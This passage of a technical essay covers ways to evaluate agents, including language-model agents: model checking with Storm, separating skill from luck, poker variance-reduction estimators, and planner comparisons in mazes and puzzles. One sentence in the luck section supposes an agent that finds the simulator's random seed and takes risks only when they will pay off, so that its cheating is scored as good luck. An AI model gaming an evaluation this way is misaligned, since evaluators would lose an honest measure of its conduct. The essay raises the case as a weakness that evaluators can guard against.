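On Frozen Lake, Mistral's probability of reaching the goal is 0, because its chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through 7 cells, including the start and the goal. Mistral also never falls in, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent does so with probability 0.18. Mistral's result would therefore look like the best in the experiment if judged only by the probability of falling in.

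Mistral must have answered "up" in every cell of the top row, because no other behaviour would produce a chain of this size. The agent starts in that row, and the border of the grid blocks any move further up. When it slips, it slides left or right along the row, which has no holes. It therefore stays in the row forever and never reaches the goal.

The reinforcement-learning agent has a 0.18 risk of falling in because it tries to reach the frisbee. Storm computes the highest possible probability of reaching the frisbee as 0.822, so even an optimal agent fails in about 18% of runs. Ranking the agents by their probability of falling in therefore places the agent that never tries to reach the frisbee above an agent that may be close to optimal.

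An evaluator can avoid this mistake by asking for both the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of falling in. One minus their sum is the probability that the agent does neither. For Mistral, the three probabilities are 0, 0 and 1.

Stock Market has the same weakness. A trader that always holds can't go bankrupt, so a bankruptcy probability of 0 doesn't show that the agent can trade. The chains for Gemma 3n and Mistral both have 48 states and 140 transitions. If they are identical, no property can distinguish the two agents. A better property for this task would be reaching the target capital of 50, which the best policy does with probability 1.

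### What the verdict covers

Storm's result applies to the language model combined with everything around it, including the parser. When DeepSeek-R1 controlled the taxi, two of its replies contained no valid action, so the parser used its preset action instead. The chain has only six states, so the preset action may have determined the move in a third of them. With a different preset action, the taxi might have run out of fuel.

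The tool queries the model once in each state and treats that reply as what the agent would do on every visit. Changing the prompt wording, the seed or the model version can change the reply, so all three are part of the tested policy. The tool also sends each prompt without any record of earlier moves, so its result may be wrong for an agent that normally sees its own transcript.

The verdict is also about the PRISM model, which may differ from the environment where the agent will run. COOL-MC can check a policy from one implementation of a task against a separately written PRISM version. It assumes no formal relation between the two, so the user has to make sure they match.

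### Agents that choose at random

When the agent's choices are random, the tool can include every action that has a positive probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight the environment's transitions by the agent's action probabilities:

$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

In their example, an agent chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and that action leads to a certain next state with probability 0.2. If no other action the agent might choose leads there, the chain moves to that state with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

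They also tested a shortcut that follows only the most probable action in each state. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. With only the most probable actions, the chain had 8,192 states and the probability of a collision was 0. With all the agent's actions, it had 40,960 states and the probability was 1. The property had no time limit, so even a small recurring risk makes the probability of an eventual collision 1. In a different task, where the agent had to avoid moving obstacles for 100 steps, both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84, but the full method took 1,325 seconds and the shortcut took 1.5.

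A result checked with a language model at temperature zero may not hold when the model is deployed with random sampling. If Mistral's agent on Frozen Lake chose a direction other than "up" once in a thousand moves, it would eventually slip out of the top row, and its probability of falling into a hole would no longer be 0. In 2025, Gross and colleagues could check only deterministic language-model policies, because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, gave no access to the token probabilities.

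COOL-MC can handle an agent whose choices the evaluator knows only roughly. It does this with a *permissive policy*, which lists several possible actions for a state without giving their probabilities. Applying the policy to the MDP produces a smaller MDP with some choices still open, and Storm can compute the best and worst results over those choices. The 2022 paper used this method for a taxi that can't tell similar fuel levels apart.

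The same idea works for a language model that gives inconsistent replies. Suppose a model in the repair sandbox is careful on its first two moves, but on the last it sometimes outputs "careful" and sometimes "forced". Its probability of a repair is between 0.875 and 0.95, and its probability of destroying the data is between 0 and 0.05. These bounds hold however often the model gives each answer, but only if the evaluator has seen every answer the model can give.

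### Policies written by a language model

Querying a language model in every state is slow when there are thousands of states. *Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, describes a method in which the language model writes the policy in advance. The language model receives the PRISM code, the property and a short description of the task, and replies with all the weights of a small neural network. COOL-MC then queries this network in each state, which is much faster than querying a language model.

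Writing weights by hand is feasible because these networks can express simple rules exactly. Their basic operation, relu(z), returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number variable f, such as the fuel level, two of these operations are enough to test whether f has reached a threshold c:

$$\text{relu}(f - c + 1) - \text{relu}(f - c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \ge c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

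Further neurons can combine such tests into rules like "if the fuel is low and the taxi is above the gas station, go down".

The experiment used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a taxi task with two jobs. Three seeds for each pair of model and task gave 18 runs. In every run, the first network reached the optimal probability of success without feedback from Storm. That probability was 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two tasks.

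This is a large improvement on the small models of 2025, but the use of newer models only partly explains it. The 2025 models received a short description of the task and one state at a time, whereas the newer models could study the environment's full code and plan a whole policy. The PRISM files are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

Storm was more useful when the goal changed from two jobs to three. Four of the six taxi networks also completed three jobs with probability 1, but the other two did so with probability 0. All six behaved perfectly until the second job was done, so checking the two-job task can't reveal the difference.

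The requirement to keep four units of fuel in reserve led to a more surprising failure. One network already met the requirement before the pipeline used the language model to correct its suboptimal actions. The share of states with an optimal action then rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One of the remaining errors must have been in a state that affected whether the requirement was met. Storm detected the failure, and the language model fixed it after one round of feedback. All six runs aimed at this requirement eventually produced a network that met it.

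The weights stay fixed after the language model writes them, so anyone can repeat the check and get the same result. This is an advantage over querying a hosted language model, whose replies may vary. But the check doesn't show how the language model would act if it were driving the taxi.

### Grading what a model says about an environment

Storm can also provide the correct answers for a test of what a language model understands. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, study language models that explain another agent's decisions. These explanations usually depend on claims such as "this was the best action" or "the goal is out of reach from here", which Storm can check exactly in a known MDP.

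Some of the questions need more than one calculation. One example is finding bottlenecks, which are states that every successful run must pass through. To test a state, the evaluator makes it final, so that no run can continue past it, and recomputes the best probability of reaching the goal. If that probability falls to 0, the state is a bottleneck.

The researchers asked up to ten kinds of question in seven environments, favouring cases they expected to be difficult. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons before answering, scored 0.85. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. When the cases were chosen randomly instead, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55, about the same as guessing.

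A good score on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a single wrong action can make an agent fail. Gross and Spieker treat correct answers as a minimum requirement for trustworthy explanations, since a model can answer correctly and still give a misleading account of why an agent acted.

### Checking generated text

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply the same software to a language model that has no environment. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token with the probability that the model gives it. The properties concern the text, such as whether it eventually mentions a man or reproduces a line from a novel.

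The number of possible texts grows so quickly that the researchers had to leave out most of them. In one experiment, they started from the words "The player won because". At each step, they kept the most probable tokens until their combined probability reached 0.8, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. All other continuations went to a final state that counted as neither male-leaning nor female-leaning. Even so, generating five tokens with an older Mistral model produced a chain of about 255,000 states. The text leaned male with probability 0.0365 and female with probability 0.0030.

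These numbers are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the model. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The missing continuations could change the comparison between men and women.

Spieker and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, address this problem by expanding the omitted branches that matter most. They also point out that these chains can never return to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer. A single pass of backward induction therefore gives the probabilities without any error from repeated approximation.

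## Separating an agent's mistakes from luck

If a language model's choices depend on its whole transcript, the evaluator can't query it once per state and has to run it in the environment. The score of a single run then depends on both the agent's choices and chance. In the repair sandbox, a reckless agent scores 1 if its forced fix happens to work, and a careful agent can score 0 through bad luck. An evaluator with the transition model can go back through a finished run and calculate how much of the score came from the agent's choices and how much came from chance.

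### Splitting the score of one run

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected score from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *regret* of the action at step t is the amount by which it falls short of the best action:

$$\delta_t = V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t).$$

It is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. The *luck* at step t is the difference between what actually happened after the action and what happens on average:

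$$\ell_t = r_t + \gamma V^{*}(s_{t+1}) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

$$r_t = V^{*}(s_t) - \gamma V^{*}(s_{t+1}) - \delta_t + \ell_t.$$

The evaluator multiplies this by γᵗ and adds up all the steps of the run. The optimal value of each state after the first then appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The value of the final state is 0. What remains is

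$$G = V^{*}(s_0) - \sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t + \sum_t \gamma^t \ell_t,$$

where G is the score of the run. This holds exactly for every single run, not just on average.

In the sandbox, the optimal value is 0.95 with three moves left, 0.90 with two and 0.80 with one. A forced fix has a regret of 0.15 with three moves left and 0.10 with two. With one move left, a forced fix is optimal and a careful fix has a regret of 0.30. The table separates regret from luck in five possible runs. Its last column is the optimal value minus the regrets, which is the score with the luck removed.

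| Run | Score | Total regret | Total luck | Score without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fix works | 1 | 0.15 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| Forced fix destroys the data | 0 | 0.15 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Careful fix works | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.95 |
| Two careful fixes fail, forced fix works | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.95 |
| Three careful fixes fail | 0 | 0.30 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

The first two runs contain the same decision and get the same adjusted score, although one repaired the server and the other wiped it.

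### Why the agent can be anything

The expected luck at each step is 0. Once the agent has chosen its action, the Markov property guarantees that the next state has the probabilities in the transition model, whatever happened earlier. The reward plus the next state's discounted value therefore averages Q\*(s, a), the amount that the definition of luck subtracts. This holds whether the agent chose its action by following a fixed rule, by rereading its transcript or at random.

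In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derive a more general version that measures actions against any chosen policy, not only the optimal one. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player called nature and make no assumption about the policy that produced the run.

The version of the sandbox with a log shows that this works for a history-dependent agent. Reading the log uses up a move, which gives it a regret of 0.05 with three moves left and 0.10 with two. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start. On heads, it tries careful fixes on its first two moves and forces on the third. On tails, it reads the log twice and then tries a careful fix, which has a regret of 0.30 with one move left. The agent's last move therefore depends on its history, even when the state is the same. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725. Its total regret is 0 on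 heads and 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.45 on tails. Subtracting the expected regret from the best achievable score of 0.95 gives the same result, 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725.

The agent must not know the outcome of a chance event before it acts. A software agent that found the simulator's random seed could take a risky action only when the action would succeed, and the evaluator would record its cheating as good luck.

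This separation works only if the environment is Markov. In the earlier example, where careful fixes either always work on a configuration or never do, once one careful fix fails, a second is certain to fail, but the evaluator's table still gives it a 0.5 probability of success. The evaluator would record a luck of −0.10 each time, so an agent that keeps repeating a hopeless action would look unlucky rather than mistaken.

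### Which mistakes cost the most

Averaging the identity over many runs removes the luck, which leaves

$$V^{*}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t\Big].$$

An agent's shortfall from the best possible score is thus the total of its expected regrets. To see where it comes from, the evaluator multiplies the regret of each action in each state by its *occupancy*, the expected number of times that the pair occurs in a run. For the agent that flips a fair coin at every move, the result is:

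| Mistake | Regret | Occupancy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fix, 3 moves left | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Forced fix, 2 moves left | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Careful fix, 1 move left | 0.30 | 0.03125 | 0.009375 |

The contributions add up to 0.096875, the gap between 0.95 and the coin-flipper's 0.853125. The careful fix on the last move is the worst single mistake, but it accounts for only a tenth of the loss because the coin-flipper rarely gets that far. Efforts to improve this agent should start with its first move.

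This equation is a special case of the *performance difference lemma*, which compares any two policies. For a policy μ that acts and a memoryless policy π that serves as the standard,

$$V^{\mu}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed difference is the *advantage* of an action. When π is optimal, regret is the negative of the advantage. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford as one of the first references for the lemma. Only the standard policy has to be memoryless, because its value must depend only on the state, though textbooks usually assume both policies are.

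### How many runs this saves

An evaluator can replace the raw score with the score without luck. Over many runs, both scores approach the same average because luck averages 0, but the score without luck varies much less from run to run. For the coin-flipper, the variance drops from about 0.125 to about 0.006. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the evaluator needs only about 1/21 as many runs.

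The reduction in variance depends on the agent. For an agent that is always careful, the variance drops from 0.109 to 0.017, a factor of 6.5. Telling this agent apart from the coin-flipper takes about 2,000 rollouts of each with raw scores and about 190 with adjusted scores. An agent that never makes a mistake gets an adjusted score of exactly 0.95 on every run.

The always-careful agent makes its only mistake on the third move, and three quarters of its runs end before then. There is a 24% chance that five runs contain no mistake. The evaluator would then see five scores of 0.95 with no spread and might conclude that the agent is perfect. Small samples of adjusted scores therefore need as much caution as small samples of raw scores.

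The evaluator needs the optimal values and a record of the states and actions in each run, but not the agent's action probabilities. This suits language models that reason at length before they act, because their action probabilities are hard to obtain.

### The advantage sum in poker

Poker researchers worked out most of these methods, because luck in poker can hide even large differences in skill. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

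Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, introduced the *advantage sum*. Their starting point was that an evaluator knows the probability of every card but not how the players decide. The evaluator picks a value function v, which is a guess at the expected final score after any history, and corrects the actual score u at each chance event:

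$$\hat{u} = u + \sum_{\text{chance events}} \Big( \sum_{e} k(e \mid h)\, v(h, e) - v(h, e_{\text{actual}}) \Big).$$

Here h is the history before the event and k(e | h) is the known probability of outcome e. The inner sum is the average guess before the card is dealt, and the last term is the guess afterward, so a good card lowers the adjusted score and a bad card raises it. If v is the optimal value function of an MDP, the correction removes exactly the luck terms defined above. The advantage sum doesn't need a Markov state, because v and k depend on the whole history, but the evaluator must know the probabilities at each chance event.

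The advantage sum is a *control variate* method, a standard way to reduce variance in simulations. Such a method takes a quantity that varies with the score and has a known average, and subtracts the quantity's deviation from that average. Here the quantity is the total luck, which averages 0.

Zinkevich and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hand between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets. Alice still plays better, because she loses less than a typical player would have with her cards.

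The same hand shows a difficulty with hidden information. Bob would have folded at the start if he had seen Alice's jacks, but his call was reasonable given what he knew. An evaluator who measures regret against the best play with all the cards visible will count part of Bob's ignorance as a mistake. Likewise, when an agent can't see the whole state of an MDP, the identity still gives the correct total, but the regrets include the loss from not knowing the state. To exclude that loss, the evaluator has to calculate the optimal values from the agent's belief state.

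### Why a wrong value function still gives the right average

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the advantage sum is unbiased for every value function, meaning its expected value equals the agent's expected score. Each correction is the difference between v after a card is dealt and the expected value of v over the possible cards, so it averages 0 whatever numbers v contains. A poor value function makes the adjusted scores noisier but doesn't raise or lower them on average.

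For example, we could crudely guess that every broken configuration in the sandbox with moves left is worth 0.5. If the agent is always careful, runs that succeed on the first move get an adjusted score of 0.75, and all other runs get 1.00. Each group makes up half of the runs, so the average is 0.875, the agent's exact score. This calculation uses none of the optimal values, and even this crude guess cuts the variance by a factor of seven.

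They also prove that when only the chance probabilities are known, the best value function is the true expected score under the players' actual play. For the coin-flipper, using its own values instead of the optimal ones lowers the variance from 0.0059 to 0.0043 and raises the saving from 21 times to 29. But an evaluator who already has the agent's own values doesn't need to run the agent. The optimal values require no knowledge of the agent, and they give the corrections a simple meaning.

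### From DIVAT to AIVAT

The first poker version of the advantage sum was DIVAT, which took its value function from a betting policy written by experts. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on two-player limit poker, where the size of each bet is fixed. It reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 5.7 in a match between a program and a copy of itself, and by a factor of 7.2 in a match between an expert and the program. After 500 hands of the second match, they could conclude with more than 99.99% confidence from the adjusted scores that the expert was winning, but couldn't conclude this even with 90% confidence from the raw winnings.

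White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, replaced the experts with machine learning. Their method, MIVAT, fits a linear value function to past hands by choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the adjusted scores. They trained on 450,000 hands of two-player poker and tested on 50,000 others. In limit poker, MIVAT did nearly as well as DIVAT. It did less well in two-player no-limit poker and in six-player poker, for which nobody had written a value function.

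White and Bowling also suggest how to apply the method to simulators too complicated to write down as a table. The evaluator can treat each call to the random-number generator as a chance event and compare the value function before and after it. This would suit many simulated environments used to test language-model agents, if the evaluator can intercept those calls and knows the distribution each one samples from.

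Neither method corrects for an agent's own random choices. Good poker players bluff at random, so some of the variance in their results comes from whether they happened to bluff in a given hand. AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, corrects for the choices of any player whose strategy is known by treating them as chance events. It also averages over all the private cards that player could have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely the player was to act the same way with it. This works because the opponent can't see those cards and so would have responded the same way.

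| Method | Probabilities the evaluator must know | Source of the value function | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVAT | Cards | Betting policy written by experts | 5.7 to 7.2 times (limit) |
| MIVAT | Cards | Fitted to earlier hands | About 5.6 times (limit), 1.7 (no-limit), 1.5 (six-player) |
| AIVAT | Cards and at least one player's strategy | A program's play against itself | About 10 times (no-limit) |

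The figures for MIVAT come from squaring the ratio of the standard deviations that White and Bowling report.

AIVAT would remove all the variance if given a perfect value function and every player's strategy. Burch and colleagues came close in Leduc poker, where the standard deviation fell from 3.5 chips to 0.004 when both players followed the strategy behind the value function. When one player instead called or raised at random, the value function fitted badly and the standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4. Using the second player's strategy as well gave a slightly higher figure of 1.8, because correcting more events with a bad value function can add noise.

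### Language models at the poker table

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, use AIVAT to score language models against a superhuman poker program. AIVAT works here even if the language model's action probabilities are unknown, because the evaluator runs the poker program and so can know its strategy. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 30. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Folding every hand loses 646. Grok 4 lost 600 with a standard error of 151, so its result was indistinguishable from folding every hand, even after the correction for luck.

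These tests cost $5,208 for 14 models, including $1,915 for GPT-5.4. Based on the benchmark's estimate that AIVAT saves a factor of ten, the same precision from raw winnings would have cost about $52,000.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a larger reduction in variance than Burch and colleagues found in no-limit poker. Over 71,439 hands from 15 configurations of language-model agents playing against a fixed opponent, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, with a range from 24 to 86. A better value function probably explains much of the difference, because the one Burch and colleagues used came from a heavily simplified game that couldn't distinguish most combinations of cards.

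All these scores measure play against one opponent. Provost and colleagues point out that their program doesn't adapt to the player it faces. A language model with predictable habits may therefore lose far more to an opponent that looks for them, and this weakness won't show up in the score even after luck is removed.

### Fitting the value function to the test

The guarantee that any value function is unbiased holds only if the evaluator chooses the function without looking at the runs it will correct. Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the correction can go badly wrong otherwise.

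Suppose an agent that always forces has ten runs in the sandbox, and nine succeed instead of the expected eight. If the value function assigns x to a repaired configuration and 0 to a destroyed one, the corrections change the average score from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.1x. With x = 1, the adjusted average is 0.8, the agent's true expected score. Any x chosen beforehand would also give 0.8 on average over many repetitions, because the corrections average 0 over all possible runs. But they need not add up to 0 in a particular sample, so an evaluator who has already seen the results can choose x = 9 and report 0, or x = −10 and report 1.9.

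When only one number can be adjusted, such manipulation also changes the spread of the scores, which might reveal it. Kim and Sandholm instead took 10,000 published hands of six-player poker between the program Pluribus and human professionals, and adjusted the value function separately for every history that the corrections used. They didn't have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards, as MIVAT does.

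In the first experiment, the researchers tuned these values to minimise the variance of the adjusted scores on the same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. Poker players consider a win rate of 100 immense. The result is also impossible, because players can only win chips that others lose.

In the second experiment, they adjusted the values to produce a chosen verdict. Ten rounds of adjustment were enough to find, for every player, one value function under which the player was winning and another under which the same player was losing on the same hands. All 28 verdicts had p-values below 10⁻⁶², far below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

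Kim and Sandholm conclude that the evaluator should fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and the original Pluribus evaluation followed it. White and Bowling also followed it by testing on hands they hadn't used for training. An evaluator who computes optimal values from a known transition model doesn't need to fit a value function to data, but should still choose the rewards, horizon and discount factor in advance.

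Li, Chen and Huang prove that the value function can keep learning during the evaluation if the evaluator fixes it before each hand and updates it only from earlier ones. Given those earlier hands, the function is fixed, so the next correction still averages 0. In their simulations of Leduc poker, the median number of hands needed to reach a precision of 0.1 chips was 3,078 with a value function that never changed, 2,280 with one that learned in this way, and 1,786 with the ideal value function.

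### Giving less weight to uncertain corrections

A learned value function is more reliable in some situations than in others. Kim and Sandholm's second proposal is to estimate this uncertainty and use it. The adjusted score of a hand is a constant plus a weighted sum of the value function's outputs. If **c** is the list of weights and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of those outputs, the uncertainty that the value function adds to the hand's score is

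$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{u}) = \mathbf{c}^{\top} \Sigma\, \mathbf{c}.$$

They then average the hands with weights inversely proportional to this variance, so that hands with doubtful corrections count less.

They tested this on the Pluribus hands with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value together with its uncertainty. They divided the hands into ten parts and scored each part with a value function trained on the other nine, so that no function was trained on the hands it scored. The weighting reduced the standard error of Pluribus's win rate from 99 to 75, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands.

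However, the raw winnings had a standard error of only 88. The learned corrections made the estimate worse, probably because computing limits restricted training to 1,000 hands at a time. The weighting more than made up for this, giving a saving of about 27% compared with no correction. The original AIVAT analysis, which had access to Pluribus's strategy, reached a standard error of 25.

The weighted result is also no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. If the agent tends to win the hands with uncertain corrections, giving those hands less weight lowers its score. Kim and Sandholm estimate this bias at 3 thousandths of a big blind for the Gaussian process, which is small compared with the standard error. They argue that it should be zero in theory for this model and for two simpler regression models, whose predicted uncertainty doesn't depend on the predicted value. But their estimate for each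 of the simpler models is 80, more than the standard error of 74, and the weighting moved Pluribus's win rate from −80 to about 0. I would therefore estimate the bias each time rather than rely on the theoretical argument alone.

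## How language-model agents' choices compare with optimal ones

Poker results show how much an agent wins or loses overall. In a small environment, an evaluator can also use a planner to find the best actions in every state and check each of the agent's choices against them. Researchers have done this with language models mostly in mazes and puzzles.

### Mazes with a shortest-path planner

The most detailed comparison is by Arghal and colleagues, who tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in mazes that it could see in full. The grids came in five sizes and six wall densities, from an open grid at density 0 to a maze without loops at density 1. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each grid. A run failed if the model didn't reach the goal within 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

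The planner was A\*, a search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest estimated total length. The estimate is the number of steps taken so far plus the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. It never exceeds the true length, so A\* always finds a shortest route. An action counts as optimal if it begins at least one shortest route to the goal. *Per-action accuracy* is the share of optimal actions in a run, averaged over runs and grids.

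| Grid size | Accuracy | Wall density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Part of the drop in the score as wall density rises comes from how the score is measured. In an open grid, two of the four directions are usually optimal, so an agent that moves at random is right up to half of the time. In a maze without loops, only one direction is optimal, so a random agent is right a quarter of the time. Even allowing for this, the model did worse in the densest mazes, where its score of 66.6% is only 55% of the way from random (25%) to perfect.

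The researchers ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting because, at higher settings, it failed to finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens on large, dense grids. The scores therefore come from a small model that reasoned briefly, and a stronger model might do much better.

### Comparing probabilities as well as actions

Arghal and colleagues also estimated the model's action probabilities by counting its actions in each cell across all runs on a grid. They couldn't use the token probabilities because these are close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning and settled on an answer.

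Pooling actions by cell is valid here because the agent's prompt shows the current grid but no earlier moves. In the mazes with keys, an evaluator would have to count actions taken with the key separately from those taken without it.

They compared these estimates with the planner's policy using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

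The divergence between two policies is 0 if they have the same action probabilities and 1 if they have no action in common. Divergence from the optimal policy rose with both grid size and wall density.

Ties between optimal actions affect this measure more than they affect accuracy, because the reference policy divides its probability equally among those actions. An agent that always picks the same one of two optimal directions has a divergence of 0.31 even though it never makes a mistake. Ties are most common in open grids, so they can't explain why the divergence was higher in dense grids.

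### Mirrored mazes and useless keys

To test whether the model depended on particular layouts, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. Each change preserves the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or success.

An unchanged average after mirroring the grids is weaker evidence against directional habits than it seems. Suppose a model tends to move right. Mirroring a grid helps it if the goal was on the left and hurts it if the goal was on the right. If the original grids favour neither side, these effects cancel out and the average doesn't change. The absolute difference in performance between each grid and its mirror image would be a better test of such habits.

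The model showed a clearer weakness in the mazes with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. However, aimless moves would also sometimes go that way, and the model made few non-optimal moves, as its accuracy was still 97.2%.

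In another maze, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. This 4.1-point difference is too small to show that the key lowered the success rate, because its standard error is about six percentage points with about 100 runs of each kind.

### Tower of Hanoi with tool calls

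In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt the puzzle through tool calls. After each move, the environment returned the new position, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks.

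With this approach, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 both began to fail at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. Failing runs often looped. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued the same way as before about 40% of the time. A shortest solution never visits a position twice, so every loop adds unnecessary moves.

As the number of disks grew, the models' choices diverged from both the optimal policy and a policy that picks valid moves at random. Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following fixed patterns. The loops support this, but the divergence from random play is poor evidence for it. Almost every position allows three moves, and an agent that always makes the same move in a given position has a divergence of 0.46 from random play, whether that move is right or wrong.

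Small samples raise the figure further. An eight-disk puzzle has 6,561 positions, and if a random agent visits one of them only once, its observed policy there puts all the probability on one move. The agent therefore also appears to be 0.46 away from random play.

The prompt in this experiment included every earlier move, so a model's policy in a given position may have changed between visits. The observed frequencies are therefore averages over different histories of moves. The experiment used only one run per condition, and its two models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

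### From correct steps to completed tasks

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, measured how often an agent takes an optimal step and how often it completes the whole task. They built three environments in which a program can compute the optimal actions at any point:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes elements from a list until it matches a target. It must work from left to right, and the positions of the remaining elements shift after each removal.
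- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a given value by opening one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes that add to its costs.

The tests mainly used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On long tasks, more than 60% of a model's steps could be optimal even when it almost never completed the task, because the chance of failure grows with each step. If a ListWorld task requires 20 removals and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, since it can't undo a mistake.

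In a maze, an agent with the same accuracy can succeed almost every time. Suppose the shortest route has 20 steps, the agent is allowed 30, and each mistake takes it one cell further from the goal. The agent can then make five mistakes and still reach the goal, and it succeeds more than 99% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't predict success from step accuracy without knowing whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

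Irreversible mistakes also make it harder to define an optimal action. Once a ListWorld agent has removed the wrong element, every action leads to a score of 0, so every action is technically optimal. Counting those actions as correct would raise the accuracy of an agent that fails early and keeps acting. It is better to leave them out or report them separately.

Rakhsha and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of help. A planning hint described a small subtask that an optimal action would accomplish. A state summary gave the current situation, such as the agent's position. Pruning removed the earlier transcript and left only the state summary.

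The most useful kind of help depended on the environment. Pruning helped most in ListWorld, and state summaries helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't searched. In GridWorld, planning hints helped but pruning made the results worse. Pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The larger models may have been relying on their own earlier reasoning, even though an agent that knows the full state doesn't, in principle, need its transcript.

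An agent that carried out every planning hint correctly would always act optimally, so any failures that remain with the hints must come from errors in carrying them out. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the difficulty of carrying out hints from the skills they wanted to study. They also ran the models with the built-in thinking mode turned off.

### Why agreement with the planner is a weak measure

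The repair sandbox shows that agreement with the optimal plan can be misleading. That plan is careful, careful, forced, and each of the three agents below differs from it in exactly one state.

| Agent's choices with 3, 2 and 1 moves left | States with an optimal choice | Per-action accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, careful, forced | 2 of 3 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Careful, forced, forced | 2 of 3 | 75% | 0.90 |
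| Careful, careful, careful | 2 of 3 | 92% | 0.875 |

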